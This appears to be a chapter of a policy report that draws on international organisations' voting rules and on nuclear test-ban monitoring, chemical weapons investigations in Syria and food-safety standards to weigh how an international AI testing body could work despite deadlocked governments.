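Four political scientists studied governing bodies instead of staff, and asked why some adopt many decisions while others are stuck. They counted the decisions that the main governing bodies of 30 organisations adopted between 1980 and 2011. Because the European Union adopts hundreds of decisions a year and the International Whaling Commission about a dozen, they compared each organisation with its own past instead of comparing raw counts. A short-term score compares one year's output with the previous three years, and a long-term score compares it with the average of all earlier years. A short-term score of 1 means no change.

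Pooling helped in the long run. Organisations at the upper quartile of pooling had a long-term score 0.14 higher than those at the lower quartile. The model predicted a rise of 0.05 after the EU's Lisbon Treaty extended majority voting in 2009, and the actual rise from 2010 to 2011 was 0.04, or about 120 decisions. The finding is somewhat fragile, because it loses statistical significance if the model does not account for events that affected all organisations in a given year.

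The researchers expected delegation to help as well, but found no benefit. On its own, more delegation went with fewer decisions. The short-term score fell from 1.14 at the lower quartile of delegation to 1.02 at the upper quartile. They suggest this is because governments spend time and effort supervising the staff they have empowered.

The effect of delegation also depended on how open an organisation was to outsiders such as charities, companies and scientists. In very open organisations, delegation was associated with more decisions. Openness worked best with majority voting. A large increase in access for outsiders lowered the long-term score by 0.17 where pooling was lowest and raised it by 0.24 where pooling was highest. This makes sense if outsiders bring useful proposals that a single government can veto.

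Majority voting is common in organisations' formal rules. The researchers cite Blake and Payton's count of 266 organisations in 2004, in which about 44% had majority voting, 18% had weighted voting (where some members' votes count for more), and 35% required unanimity or consensus. Lall's survey suggests that many of the organisations with majority voting seldom use it.

### Does formal design matter?

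Lall finds that formal design hardly matters, while the study of 30 organisations finds that it does. Much of this disagreement arises because the researchers measured different things. Suppose an AI testing organisation's council is deadlocked and adopts nothing for a year, but its staff have a standing mandate and publish forty evaluations. A count of council decisions would put the organisation's output at zero, while donors might rate it excellent.

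Lall also mostly compares organisations with one another, because few of them changed much between 2008 and 2018, while the other study follows each organisation through three decades of reforms. So changing UNESCO's voting rule could lead it to adopt more decisions, even if the rule does not explain why donors prefer the World Bank.

Lall's formal index also adds points for majority voting to points for the powers of staff. If majority voting helps an organisation and delegating powers to staff hinders it, as the decision counts suggest, the combined index could show no effect even though both matter.

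Some of the disagreement remains, because it is unclear why a majority-voting rule would make governments more productive if they rarely use it. Perhaps a lone objector gives way because it knows it would lose a vote. Lall's question about how decisions are usually made would not detect this effect. For an AI testing body, such a rule would be most useful when staff needed something new from the council, such as permission to test for a danger that the mandate did not mention.

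### Which organisations survive

Staff can keep working through a dispute between governments only if their organisation survives it. Almost 40% of the international organisations created since 1815 no longer exist, according to CORDIS's *Who gets to live forever?*, a report on an EU research project. Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, studied 150 organisations between 1815 and 2014 to learn why some survive outside pressure. Secretariat size was the only significant variable that explained why organisations ceased to exist, and those with large staffs coped better.

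This is encouraging for anyone who wants to build a large testing staff, but cause and effect are again hard to separate. Governments give more staff to organisations they value, and may cut the staff of those they are about to abandon. Organisations can also survive while performing poorly. The FAO, founded in 1945, has had some of the worst ratings in Lall's data.

The figures also stop in 2014. *The Survival of International Organizations* (Dijkstra, von Allwörden and colleagues, 2025) links these organisations' troubles over the past decade to populism, the Trump presidency and more assertive emerging powers. A large staff is expensive, and it may protect an organisation less when the hostile government is also its main funder.

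Debre and Dijkstra found that organisations whose members wanted different things were, by contrast, more likely to be replaced by a successor. Dijkstra (2023), in *Governance abhors a vacuum*, examined 26 major organisations that had closed and found that legal arrangements and assets passed to a successor in 21 cases. The FAO, for instance, took over those of the International Institute of Agriculture. An AI testing staff that documented its methods and kept its past results in good order might therefore leave records that a successor could use, even if governments closed the organisation.

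### What ministries think of international staff

Lall asked international officials about their own freedom, but the people they advise may see them differently. Liese, Herold and colleagues (2021), in *The heart of bureaucratic power*, asked officials in the policy units of national ministries in 121 countries how far they recognised the expertise of nine international staffs on eight topics in agriculture and finance. Asking by topic was sensible, since a ministry may trust an organisation's crop statistics but ignore its advice on farm subsidies. Likewise, a ministry might trust an international team to measure an AI model's hacking ability but not to judge whether the model could escape human control.

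*Mind the Gap?* (2020) compares the expert authority that international staffs have on paper with the authority they have in practice at the World Bank, the IMF, the OECD, the FAO and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. On average, the two matched. Lall found almost no connection between rules and practice, but that finding concerns autonomy, which depends on whether governments leave the staff alone, not on whether others defer to the staff's knowledge. A government can trust the FAO's harvest figures and still insist on controlling the FAO's budget. Five organisations are also too few to show whether authority on paper generally matches authority in practice.

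Governments would have to see an AI testing staff as impartial as well as expert. Even if they accepted that an international team was skilled, Chinese officials might suspect it of going easy on American models, and American officials might worry about who would get its findings. Such suspicions don't come up much with advice on crops, because a ministry loses little by listening to it. An AI test can embarrass a country's leading company or reveal what its best model can do, so ministries that defer to international experts on farming may be much less willing to do so on AI.

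## Case history: monitoring nuclear tests without a treaty in force

Nuclear weapons tests are at least as sensitive for governments as AI tests, yet technical work on detecting them has been ahead of political agreement for fifty years. Scientists from rival countries started designing a worldwide monitoring system in 1976, and governments adopted a test ban in 1996. The ban has never entered into force, but most of the monitoring system is running.

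### The Group of Scientific Experts

Governments were already arguing about detection in the 1950s. In 1957 the United States set off a small bomb under the Nevada desert, and its Atomic Energy Commission announced that instruments had picked up the shock no more than 400 km away. Seismologists protested, and the estimate rose to 3,700 km. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) also describes a 1958 conference in Geneva that discussed how many suspicious tremors inspectors would need to visit each year. The Soviet estimate was 20 and the American one was 100. Each estimate suited the government that made it, because the Soviet Union wanted few foreign inspectors and the United States wanted many.

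Experts still met occasionally. After a meeting in 1973, two Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, decided that the experts would make no progress unless they worked together continuously under a mandate from governments. On 22 July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts. American, Indian, Egyptian and Japanese scientists came to the first session. Soviet scientists had joined by the following summer, and Chinese scientists were attending by 1986. Members came as national delegates, so they were less independent than experts serving in a personal capacity.

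The group had a narrow mandate to specify a network of seismic stations, the links for sending their data, and the centres that would process the data. Others were responsible for negotiating a ban. The group practised mainly on earthquakes, which probably made cooperation easier, since a country that shares its earthquake recordings reveals little about its weapons.

### Three trials

The first trial ran from 15 October to 14 December 1984. Analysts measured the arrival times and strengths of signals on their seismograms, and national centres sent the measurements over the World Meteorological Organization's network to experimental international centres. According to the Conference on Disarmament (1986), the network carried the data reliably in many parts of the world and most procedures worked. The delegates had more difficulty agreeing on a report, and were still redrafting it in March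 1986, more than a year after the last bulletin. Some also wanted the group's future work to reflect progress towards a treaty, while others said this was outside its technical responsibilities. The group continued without settling this disagreement, and in 1987 agreed to hold a second trial.

That trial took place between April and June 1991. Thirty-four countries supplied data from 60 stations for 42 days, this time including full recordings as well as summary figures. Centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington each analysed the data and compared results daily. Only about 40% of the events in the final bulletins appeared in all four centres' results, and 60% appeared in at least three. The Conference on Disarmament (1991) also reports that about half the stations were in or around Europe, with few in Africa and South America. Roughly a fifth of the signals arrived after the deadline,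 and the centres failed to match more than half of all signals to any event. The trial was useful because the group found these problems before any government had to rely on the system in a crisis.

For the third trial, which began in January 1995, a single international centre in Arlington, Virginia, replaced the previous four. More than 50 countries took part. The plan called for 58 primary and 93 auxiliary seismic stations, and the centre eventually drew on more than 200 facilities of several kinds. It ran continuously until February 2000 and issued bulletins covering 99,212 events. Ringdal (1996) credits the group with making seismic monitoring the most developed of the methods planned for the test ban. Ringdal had been the group's scientific secretary and Console was a member, so both may be too generous to the group, but the centre's software later ran the permanent system in Vienna.

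### A ban that needs 44 ratifications

Governments were negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in Geneva while the third trial was under way. The conference worked by consensus, which let India block the text. Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later* (2026) recounts that the Australian ambassador, Richard Butler, then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which could adopt it by majority vote. The Assembly adopted it on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3, with India, Bhutan and Libya against.

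Butler had got round India's veto, but the treaty enters into force only 180 days after all 44 states named in it have ratified, so any of them can block it by doing nothing. All 44 had nuclear reactors and had taken part in the negotiations. So far, 179 states have ratified the treaty. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports that nine of the 44 required ratifications are still missing. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified but withdrew its ratification in 2023. The US Senate voted against ratification in 1999. None of China, Russia and the United States wants to be bound alone, and AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026) reports that Robert Floyd, who heads the monitoring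 staff, has suggested they ratify together.

### A temporary body with a standing mandate

Without waiting for the 44 states to ratify, the signatories passed a resolution on 19 November 1996 setting up a Preparatory Commission, in which every signatory has a seat. Its staff, the Provisional Technical Secretariat, started work in Vienna in March 1997. The organisation is usually known as the CTBTO, although the permanent body of that name will exist only when the treaty enters into force.

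The commission's mandate is to promote ratification and to ensure that the monitoring system is ready when the treaty takes effect. The second task gives the staff a lot of room to act, because nobody can show that a worldwide network is ready without building and running it. The G-77 and China (2026), a bloc of developing countries, still insists that the network is "provisional and testing in nature", though the staff have been running parts of it for more than twenty years.

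In the earlier example of three governments, staff had the most freedom when they already had a mandate and governments needed unanimity to take it away. The test-ban staff are partly in this position. A government that refuses to ratify keeps the treaty out of force, but the monitoring continues. But the commission has to approve each budget, and in practice it looks for consensus. In June 2026 the EU (2026) was still hoping to reach "consensus on the 2027 budget". A reluctant government can therefore hold spending down, even if it cannot easily close the network.

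At the end of 2025 the secretariat had 325 staff, 103 of them in the data centre. Its 2026 budget is about $139 million, the same as in 2025 before inflation. The treaty provides for 337 facilities in 89 countries, and the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) shows how many of them the staff have certified as meeting the technical requirements.

| Facility | What it does | Planned | Certified, end of 2025 |
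|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic station | Records ground vibrations continuously | 50 | 45 |
| Auxiliary seismic station | Supplies extra recordings on request | 120 | 110 |
| Hydroacoustic station | Listens for sound in the oceans | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound station | Picks up very low sound in the air | 60 | 54 |
| Radionuclide station | Collects radioactive particles, and at some sites gases | 80 | 73 |
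| Radionuclide laboratory | Analyses samples from the stations | 16 | 14 |
| Total | | 337 | 307 |

The total was still 307, or 91%, at the end of June 2026. Certified stations can break down. In 2025 the staff made 18 urgent purchases for stations that had stopped working properly or were about to, and worked on repairs or upgrades at more than 130 stations. China, which has not ratified, had a new infrasound station certified that year.

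### From sensor to bulletin

When a bomb explodes underground, the fastest waves travel through the rock at roughly 8 km a second, so a station 1,000 km away detects them after about two minutes. The station sends its recording to Vienna in near real time by satellite, mobile network or cable. Software there picks out signals above the background noise and works out which signals from different stations came from the same event.

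The software then estimates where and when the event happened. The arrival time at each station equals the time of the event plus the wave's travel time, which depends on distance and depth. The calculation has four unknowns (latitude, longitude, depth and time of the event), so it needs at least four arrival times, and more will reduce the error. In 2025 the governments' technical working group approved a new program for this step, which weighs possible events by how probable they are given all the signals.

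Analysts check the automatic list, correct it and issue the Reviewed Event Bulletin. The data centre also calculates measurements, such as depth, that help governments screen out natural events. An event 100 km underground, for instance, is far too deep to be a buried bomb.

Vibrations can show that something exploded, but not that the explosion was nuclear. To establish that, the network looks for radioactive particles and gases, particularly xenon, which can seep out of an underground test. The wind may take days or weeks to carry xenon to a station, and staff use weather models to trace where it came from. Reactors and factories that make medical isotopes also release xenon, so staff need to know the normal background level. The G-77 notes that staff may not start new campaigns to measure this background until member states agree on guidance, which they had not done by September 2026.

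### Staff supply the data and governments judge

The secretariat sends its data and bulletins to the signatories "for their assessment", as the CTBTO puts it. Its staff report when and where an event happened and how large it was, and each government then decides whether it was a nuclear test. Governments also receive the raw recordings, so their own scientists can redo the analysis.

This split, in which staff supply the data and governments judge it, goes back to the Group of Scientific Experts. By 1991 the group had not addressed how to tell explosions from earthquakes, though it reported that the question was crucial for governments' own monitoring. Leaving the verdict to governments makes the staff's work easier to accept, since a country can receive the data without agreeing in advance to let foreigners judge it. But the split favours countries with good seismologists. To narrow the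 gap, the secretariat gives national centres free software and training, and since 2022 it has helped 17 countries set up or revive a centre. AI testing could use a similar split.

The system's main practical test has been the nuclear tests North Korea announced on 9 October 2006, 25 May 2009, 12 February 2013, 6 January 2016, 9 September 2016 and 3 September 2017. According to the CTBTO (2025), the network detected all six. In 2013 governments had an automatic estimate of the time, place and size little more than an hour after the explosion, before North Korea announced it. Radioactive xenon from that test did not reach a station in Japan until about 55 days later. After the 2009 test the network found no radioactive trace, so governments had to rely on the vibrations, their own intelligence and North Korea's announcement.

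The network detected all six North Korean tests, which is a good record, but North Korea wanted the world to know about them. Their detection provides little evidence of how often the network would miss a much smaller explosion that somebody was trying to hide. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds no known major failure of the network, though nobody would know about a test that everyone missed.

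### Threats and unpaid bills in 2025 and 2026

In late 2025 President Trump accused Russia and China of secret testing and said that the Defense Department had instructions to test "on an equal basis". Both countries deny this. A Russian deputy foreign minister replied that Russia would resume testing only if the United States did so first. In *The CTBT at 30*, a September 2026 speech, Arms Control Association director Daryl Kimball said that the administration had taken no active steps to resume explosive testing that year but was probably still exploring its options.

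Russia's withdrawal of its ratification has damaged the monitoring less than one might expect. Russia is still a signatory and a member of the commission. In 2025 it hosted a training course for its station operators, and the secretariat was renewing equipment at three Russian sites.

Unpaid dues may be a bigger threat. By the end of 2025, governments had paid about 84% of that year's dues, compared with about 94% a year earlier. The CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2026) shows that by 21 June 2026, 91 governments had paid their 2026 dues in full and 28, including China and Russia, had paid part. The United States was on neither list. The Hudson Institute, a conservative American think tank, puts American contributions at about $29 million a year, roughly a fifth of the budget. It objects to paying that much for an "interim" body that has lasted nearly three decades, especially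 as the United States already pays for its own monitoring stations.

Washington has fallen behind on its payments before. The Washington Times (2007) reported that the United States lost its vote in the commission that year after running up $38 million in arrears, and that staff warned they could not finish the network without the money. The network has since grown, but it is now older and needs more repairs. By September 2026 the G-77 was describing a "liquidity crisis", and the staff had begun cutting costs. The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reports that the EU was worried about keeping data flowing on a frozen budget.

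### Why staff cannot settle the accusations

Floyd says the network can detect any nuclear weapon test explosion on the planet. Kimball thinks it might miss very small ones, the kind the United States accuses Russia and China of conducting. Inspectors could look for evidence on the ground, but the treaty allows on-site inspections only once it is in force. Even then, 30 of the 51 members of its executive council would have to approve each one. By refusing to ratify the treaty, the United States helps keep out inspectors who might be able to check its accusation.

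The inspection division's 33 staff still prepare for inspections, and they planned a six-week exercise in Namibia for October and November 2026. It would be the third on this scale, after Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014, according to Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO's Integrated Field Exercise In 2026* (2025). Until the treaty is in force, they are not allowed to inspect a suspected test site in Nevada or western China.

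Kimball wants the nuclear powers to open their test sites to one another voluntarily in the meantime. In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the American nuclear weapons agency, suggested that the United States, Russia and China could bring radiation detectors to each other's permitted experiments. This would not require ratification, but each government would have to invite two others that it distrusts.

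### How far the comparison with AI holds

The nuclear case is good evidence that technical staff can build and run a measuring system while powerful governments block the treaty it was meant to serve. The staff were helped by having a standing mandate and not having to judge anyone. The case is weaker evidence that technical work brings political agreement closer. The Group of Scientific Experts worked for almost two decades before serious treaty negotiations began, and by then the Cold War had ended. But because of the group's work, governments had a tested design for monitoring a ban when they finally wanted one.

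The strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones, so Baker similarly recommends that countries build a limited verification system for AI early, with powers they can expand quickly if they later agree to.

Nuclear monitors have one great advantage over AI testers, because an explosion sends waves across borders. North Korea never signed the treaty, but stations in other countries still recorded its tests. AI testers have no similar way to measure remotely how well a model can hack. Anyone can test a model that its developer has released for download, but testing the most advanced closed models properly usually requires the developer's consent, and sometimes its government's. In this respect AI testers are more like nuclear safeguards inspectors, who need a government's permission to enter its plants.

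## Case history: chemical weapons investigations after a Security Council veto

The nuclear monitoring staff leave governments to decide whether an explosion was a bomb test. Until 2018, the staff of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) had a similar limit and could report that somebody had used poison gas in Syria, but not who. After Russia used its Security Council veto to end a separate investigation that could identify the attackers, other governments gave that task to the OPCW's staff by majority vote.

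### Three bodies and their voting rules

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has 193 member states and implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1997 that bans making, keeping or using chemical weapons. Article VIII of the convention divides the OPCW's work among three bodies.

| Body | Who belongs | How it decides matters of substance |
|---|---|---|
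| Conference of the States Parties | All members, with one vote each | By consensus if possible. If 24 hours of further talks fail, by two-thirds of members present and voting |
| Executive Council | 41 states, elected for two years | By two-thirds of all 41, which means 28 votes |
| Technical Secretariat | The Director-General, inspectors and other staff | No vote. Staff carry out inspections and any tasks the other two bodies delegate |

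No government has a veto in the OPCW's Conference of the States Parties or its Executive Council. A proposal in the Executive Council needs 28 votes however many members take part, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. Abstentions do not count in the Conference.

Secretariat staff may not take instructions from any government, and the Director-General can serve at most two four-year terms. Governments still have some control over who inspects them. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, a state can reject a proposed inspector without giving a reason, but once notified of an inspection, it cannot remove anyone from the team.

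### How the staff test laboratories

The OPCW sends many of its samples to national laboratories, several of which belong to armies. A government accused of using nerve gas is unlikely to trust a rival's army chemists, so OPCW staff regularly test all the laboratories in the same way.

One laboratory prepares the test by adding weapons-related chemicals to soil or another material. It sends each participant two sets of three samples. Each set has a sample with the test chemicals, a sample of the same material with nothing added, and a control containing known chemicals. Participants have 15 days to analyse the samples and report their results, according to *Operational Requirements, Criteria and Analysis Strategy for an OPCW-Designated Laboratory* (Bekiroğlu Ataş, 2024). Bekiroğlu Ataş, who heads a Turkish laboratory that has passed the test, adds that one or two of the chemicals are often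 missing from the databases chemists use to identify them.

In the test that ended in March 2026, a South Korean laboratory prepared the samples and a Spanish one helped to evaluate the reports. Participants had to find seven chemicals. OPCW (2026) published the names and grades of the 25 regular participants.

| Grade | Chemicals identified with enough supporting data | Laboratories |
|---|---|---|
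| A | All seven | 12 |
| B | Six | 8 |
| C | Four or five | 3 |
| D | Three or fewer | 2 |

Laboratories get no credit for naming a chemical correctly unless they support the identification with good data. A Hungarian army laboratory reported all seven chemicals but got a D because its data for each were insufficient. Twelve laboratories got an A, including two each from Russia and China and one each from Iran, Britain and the United States.

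A *designated laboratory* may analyse real samples for the OPCW. To become one, a laboratory needs outside accreditation and at least two A's and a B in its last three tests, which allows it to miss one chemical across the three. It must normally take a test every year to keep its status. OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 designated laboratories in 24 countries, including four laboratories under temporary suspension. These are presumably the ones in India, Japan, Poland and Romania that recently scored a C or D, since no others did.

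The staff test laboratories separately on samples from people and animals, and in these tests they penalize false alarms more heavily than misses. Under the OPCW's *Designation of Laboratories for the Analysis of Authentic Biomedical Samples* (2015), a laboratory faces suspension if it misses several chemicals, but loses its designation if it reports a chemical that isn't in the sample. This seems right, since a false alarm in a real case could lead to a false accusation against a government.

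### How several laboratories support one finding

OPCW's *Sampling and Analysis LAB* describes how inspectors divide a real sample into eight portions. They give one to the inspected state, use two on site and keep five in case they need outside analysis. If they do, the treaty requires at least two designated laboratories to analyse the sample. Before sending the samples out, the staff give them new codes and add blanks and controls.

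If two laboratories each have a 1% chance of wrongly reporting a nerve agent, and their errors are independent, both will do so in only one of 10,000 cases. The inspected state can also have its own portion of the sample analysed, which makes it harder for the staff to misreport the result.

This calculation covers only laboratory mistakes. If somebody contaminated the soil before the inspectors divided it, every laboratory would correctly find the same misleading chemical. The staff therefore need a record of who held the sample at every stage, which is hard to obtain in a war zone. Chemists also cannot tell from a sample alone who released the gas.

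The OPCW does not disclose which laboratories it uses in a particular case. This protects the laboratories from pressure, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether OPCW staff chose laboratories from both sides of a dispute.

### Investigating Syria, 2014 to 2017

Syria joined the convention in 2013 under Western pressure, after allegations that its forces had used poison gas. When new allegations of chlorine attacks followed, the Director-General announced a Fact-Finding Mission on 29 April 2014. Syria accepted the mission and promised to protect it in areas under government control. OPCW (2014) records that delegations at the Executive Council gave the mission their full support. The mission could determine only whether somebody had used toxic chemicals as weapons, not who. Syria would probably not have agreed to a wider mandate.

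In August 2015 the Security Council, with Russian and American support, created the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism to identify those responsible for chemical attacks. It took up cases in which the Fact-Finding Mission had found that an attack had happened or had likely happened. The joint investigators corrected some of the mission's findings but confirmed most. The Trench, a specialist website on chemical and biological disarmament, compares this process to peer review.

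The investigators blamed Syrian forces for three attacks in 2014 and 2015, and Syria for the sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun on 4 April 2017. They also blamed the Islamic State group for attacks in 2015 and 2016. Russia rejected the findings against its Syrian ally and, as the Arms Control Association's *Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe* recounts, demanded substantial reform of the investigation. It complained, among other things, that the investigators had not visited Khan Shaykhun. The area was too dangerous to visit, so they had to rely more on samples and witnesses that others had supplied.

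The joint investigation's mandate would lapse unless the Security Council renewed it, so one reluctant member could end the work, as in the earlier example with three governments. On 24 October 2017, eleven of the Council's fifteen members voted for renewal, but Russia vetoed it, according to the UN meeting record. Russia also vetoed an American draft on 16 November, and a rival Bolivian draft failed at the same meeting. The next day the Council failed to agree even on a 30-day extension, and the mandate expired at midnight.

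The investigators issued their report on Khan Shaykhun on 26 October, two days after the first veto, although people often describe the vetoes as a response to its finding. Russia may have expected the finding, or it may have objected to the investigators' methods regardless of the result.

### The vote of June 2018

Russia also blocked later attempts to set up a new investigation through the Security Council. On 30 May 2018 eleven countries, including Britain, the United States and Japan, asked for a special session of the OPCW Conference instead. Britain had its own reason to act, because a former Russian spy had been poisoned with a nerve agent in Salisbury that March. A request for a special session needs the support of a third of the members, and OPCW (2018) announced that more than the required 64 supported this one.

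The Director-General, Ahmet Üzümcü, had informally helped set the agenda. In speeches that May and June, he called the failure to identify attackers a "major gap" and supported giving the OPCW that task, according to the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame*. He had no vote, but was well placed to explain what the staff could do.

The session opened on 26 June with 152 states present. OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session* (2018) shows that opponents forced a vote on the agenda and lost it by 98 to 9. They then proposed five amendments to the British draft and lost each vote by a margin of more than 50. On 27 June the Conference adopted the draft by 82 votes to 24.

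With 106 votes cast, the proposal needed 71. The 82 states in favour were 54% of those attending and 42% of all members, so the proposal would have failed if abstentions had counted. Many governments that did not want to support an accusation against Syria or offend Russia could choose not to vote.

Reuters' *Russia Envoy* (2018) described the opponents as Russia, Iran, Syria and their allies. The official list also includes India, South Africa and the Philippines, so opposition extended beyond Russia's closest partners.

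The OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018), a decision its Conference adopted, requires staff to identify the perpetrators of certain chemical attacks in Syria. These are attacks where the Fact-Finding Mission had found that chemical weapons were used or likely used, and on which the joint investigators had not reported. Staff send their findings to the Executive Council and the UN Secretary-General. The decision also lets any member investigating an attack on its own territory ask the Director-General for experts to help identify the attackers.

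### Whether the Conference could give staff this power

Russia argued that the vote was illegal. The head of its delegation made three main objections (Kalamanov, 2018, *Statement by Mr G.V. Kalamanov*). He argued that the convention gave no part of the OPCW a mandate to assign blame, so members would have to amend it first. He also argued that assigning blame was part of taking coercive measures against a state, which only the Security Council could do. Finally, he said the OPCW had no right to judge the joint investigators' reports because it had not created their investigation.

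The supporters relied on the convention's existing text, which allows the Conference to decide on any matter within the treaty's scope and requires staff to carry out functions the Conference delegates to them. Under the annex on investigations, inspectors must also include in their reports any information that might help identify the origin of the weapons used. In its 2018 decision, the Conference closely followed that wording when it asked staff for information "potentially relevant to the origin of those chemical weapons".

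The supporters have the better argument on delegation. Naming an attacker is also different from punishing one, and the decision left punishment to governments. Russia had a stronger case that members were taking on something new, since the OPCW had existed for 21 years without assigning blame in this way.

The choice of procedure mattered because a formal amendment to the convention fails if a single member votes against it. If the Conference had accepted Russia's argument that an amendment was required, Russia would have regained the veto that the other governments were trying to avoid.

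### Why changing forum worked

The chemical weapons vote took effect at once because it required no new ratifications, whereas the nuclear test-ban treaty still needed 44 after its change of forum. By joining the chemical weapons convention, Russia and Syria had already accepted its two-thirds voting rule and its clause on delegated tasks. The OPCW also already had inspectors, laboratories and a budget.

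In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) drew lessons for AI from the OPCW and four other security arrangements. They stress the value of strong inspection powers, and their cases also show the value of majority voting. Countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement coordinate export controls by consensus, and critics accuse Russia of blocking updates to the arrangement's control lists.

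Governments deadlocked over AI testing have no such treaty to turn to. If they create a new testing body, they could adopt two-thirds voting and let its governing body delegate new tasks to the staff. But any government that remembers the June 2018 vote will know how others could use those clauses later. A government with leading AI developers might refuse to join without a veto, or insist on a list of tasks the staff may never take on.

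### The attribution team and the Douma dispute

The Secretariat set up an Investigation and Identification Team, which identifies a party as the attacker when it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that the party was responsible. International fact-finding bodies often use this standard. It is lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt, so a criminal court would have to examine the evidence again before convicting anyone.

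In its first report, in April 2020, the team blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017, two with sarin and one with chlorine. In later reports, it blamed Syrian forces for chlorine attacks on Saraqib and Douma in 2018, and Islamic State for a mustard gas attack on Marea in 2015. Syria denied using chemical weapons and refused to work with the team, which therefore could not visit the attack sites.

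The fiercest argument was about Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus where dozens of people died on 7 April 2018. In March 2019 the Fact-Finding Mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, had been used there as a weapon. That May an internal assessment by an OPCW engineer, Ian Henderson, leaked. Henderson thought that two gas cylinders found in damaged buildings were more likely to have been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. Another former inspector complained that managers had removed doubts from an earlier draft. Russia and Syria said that these criticisms supported their claim that rebels had staged the attack.

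Fernando Arias, by then Director-General, replied that Henderson had not been a member of the mission and had worked with incomplete information. The attribution team later examined the staging theory and asked outside experts to study the damage. In January 2023 it concluded that a Syrian helicopter had dropped both cylinders.

The later study is stronger evidence because the team had more time and material and considered Henderson's explanation directly. But the organisation was in effect checking its own work. The managers might have avoided some of the damage by publishing the disagreement themselves. The convention lets inspectors attach "differing observations" to an ordinary inspection report, and a published dissent with a reply would have been harder to present as a cover-up. AI testers who disagree about what a model can do could use the same practice.

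### Divided members and little punishment

The yearbook of SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, describes the strain on the OPCW in 2018 as unprecedented. Members were soon also quarrelling over the budget, which paid for the new team. They adopted annual budgets by 99 votes to 27 in 2018 and 106 to 19 in 2019. Russia and its allies could not block the funding because a budget needed only a two-thirds majority, but the OPCW had given up some of its habit of deciding by consensus.

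Russia stayed in the OPCW, and Russian laboratories still take the organization's tests. Laboratories value designation as a mark of quality, which gives them a reason to keep taking the tests whatever their country's diplomats think of the attribution team.

The findings led to few penalties. After the first report, the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to put matters right and ordered twice-yearly inspections of two sites involved in launching the attacks. Syria did not comply. In April 2021 the Conference voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's voting rights, the first time it had done this to any member. i24NEWS's *OPCW restores Syria's voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* calls the suspension largely symbolic. Only the Security Council could impose sanctions binding on all states, and Russia could still veto them.

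### Since the fall of Assad

Insurgents overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, and the new government opened sites that inspectors had been unable to enter. Assad's government had declared 26 sites, but the OPCW had information about more than 100 others. The Syrian delegate quoted in the UN's *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons* said OPCW staff had made eight trips to 23 sites by January 2026. In May the OPCW announced the discovery of dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets.

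The discoveries confirm that Assad's government had hidden weapons, as the OPCW had long suspected. They do not prove who carried out each attack, although documents and witnesses may now help establish that. Syria has handed over more than 100,000 pages about the old programme, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026). OPCW staff had been able to attribute attacks without the Syrian government's help, but they needed its permission to search Syria for hidden weapons.

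The Executive Council restored Syria's voting rights in July 2026, as AP (2026) reports. In August, inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first declared chemical weapons destroyed in Syria since 2014. Syria now wants a timetable for completing the work and ending the special measures against it. In November, survivors of the attacks came to the annual conference in The Hague to ask that those responsible face justice.

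## Case histories: food safety, measurement standards and money-laundering reviews

The governments that lost the 2018 vote on chemical weapons could not stop OPCW staff from naming attackers in Syria. A government that loses a vote on food safety can usually keep its own rules, because international food standards are not binding. Governments also disagree about measurement and money laundering, and they have organised the technical work differently in each field.

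### Food safety: experts assess, governments decide

The FAO and the World Health Organization jointly run the Codex Alimentarius Commission, where governments agree on international food standards. Codex separates *risk assessment*, working out how much of a substance people can safely eat, from *risk management*, deciding what to allow. Governments handle risk management themselves, by consensus if they can and otherwise by simple majority. They leave the assessment of additives and veterinary drugs to the Joint Expert Committee on Food Additives. FAO (2012) describes the committee's members as independent experts whom the two agencies bring together.

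The experts assess a drug by taking the highest dose that caused no harm in studies of animals or people and dividing it by a safety factor. This gives the acceptable daily intake, the amount a person could eat every day for a lifetime without appreciable risk. For ractopamine, which farmers add to feed to keep pigs and cattle lean, the experts set this at 1 microgram per kilogram of body weight, or 60 micrograms a day for a 60 kg person. The commission then considered limits on how much of the drug could remain in meat. 3tres3's *UN food safety body sets limits on ractopamine* gives them as 10 micrograms per kilogram of muscle, 40 per kilogram of liver and 90 per kilogram of kidney.

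A person who eats 300 g of muscle, 100 g of liver and 50 g of kidney in a day, all with ractopamine at the limit, takes in 3 + 4 + 4.5 = 11.5 micrograms of the drug, about a fifth of the acceptable amount. The real margin is smaller because the drug's breakdown products also count.

The committee confirmed in 2004, 2006 and 2010 that the meat was safe, and 27 regulators around the world agreed, according to *Codex approves standard for ractopamine* (2012). Governments still could not agree on the limits, and in July 2011, with 136 countries present, the commission failed again to set them. The US trade office (USTR) and agriculture department complained in a joint statement that "political considerations should not cloud the decisions" of a food safety authority.

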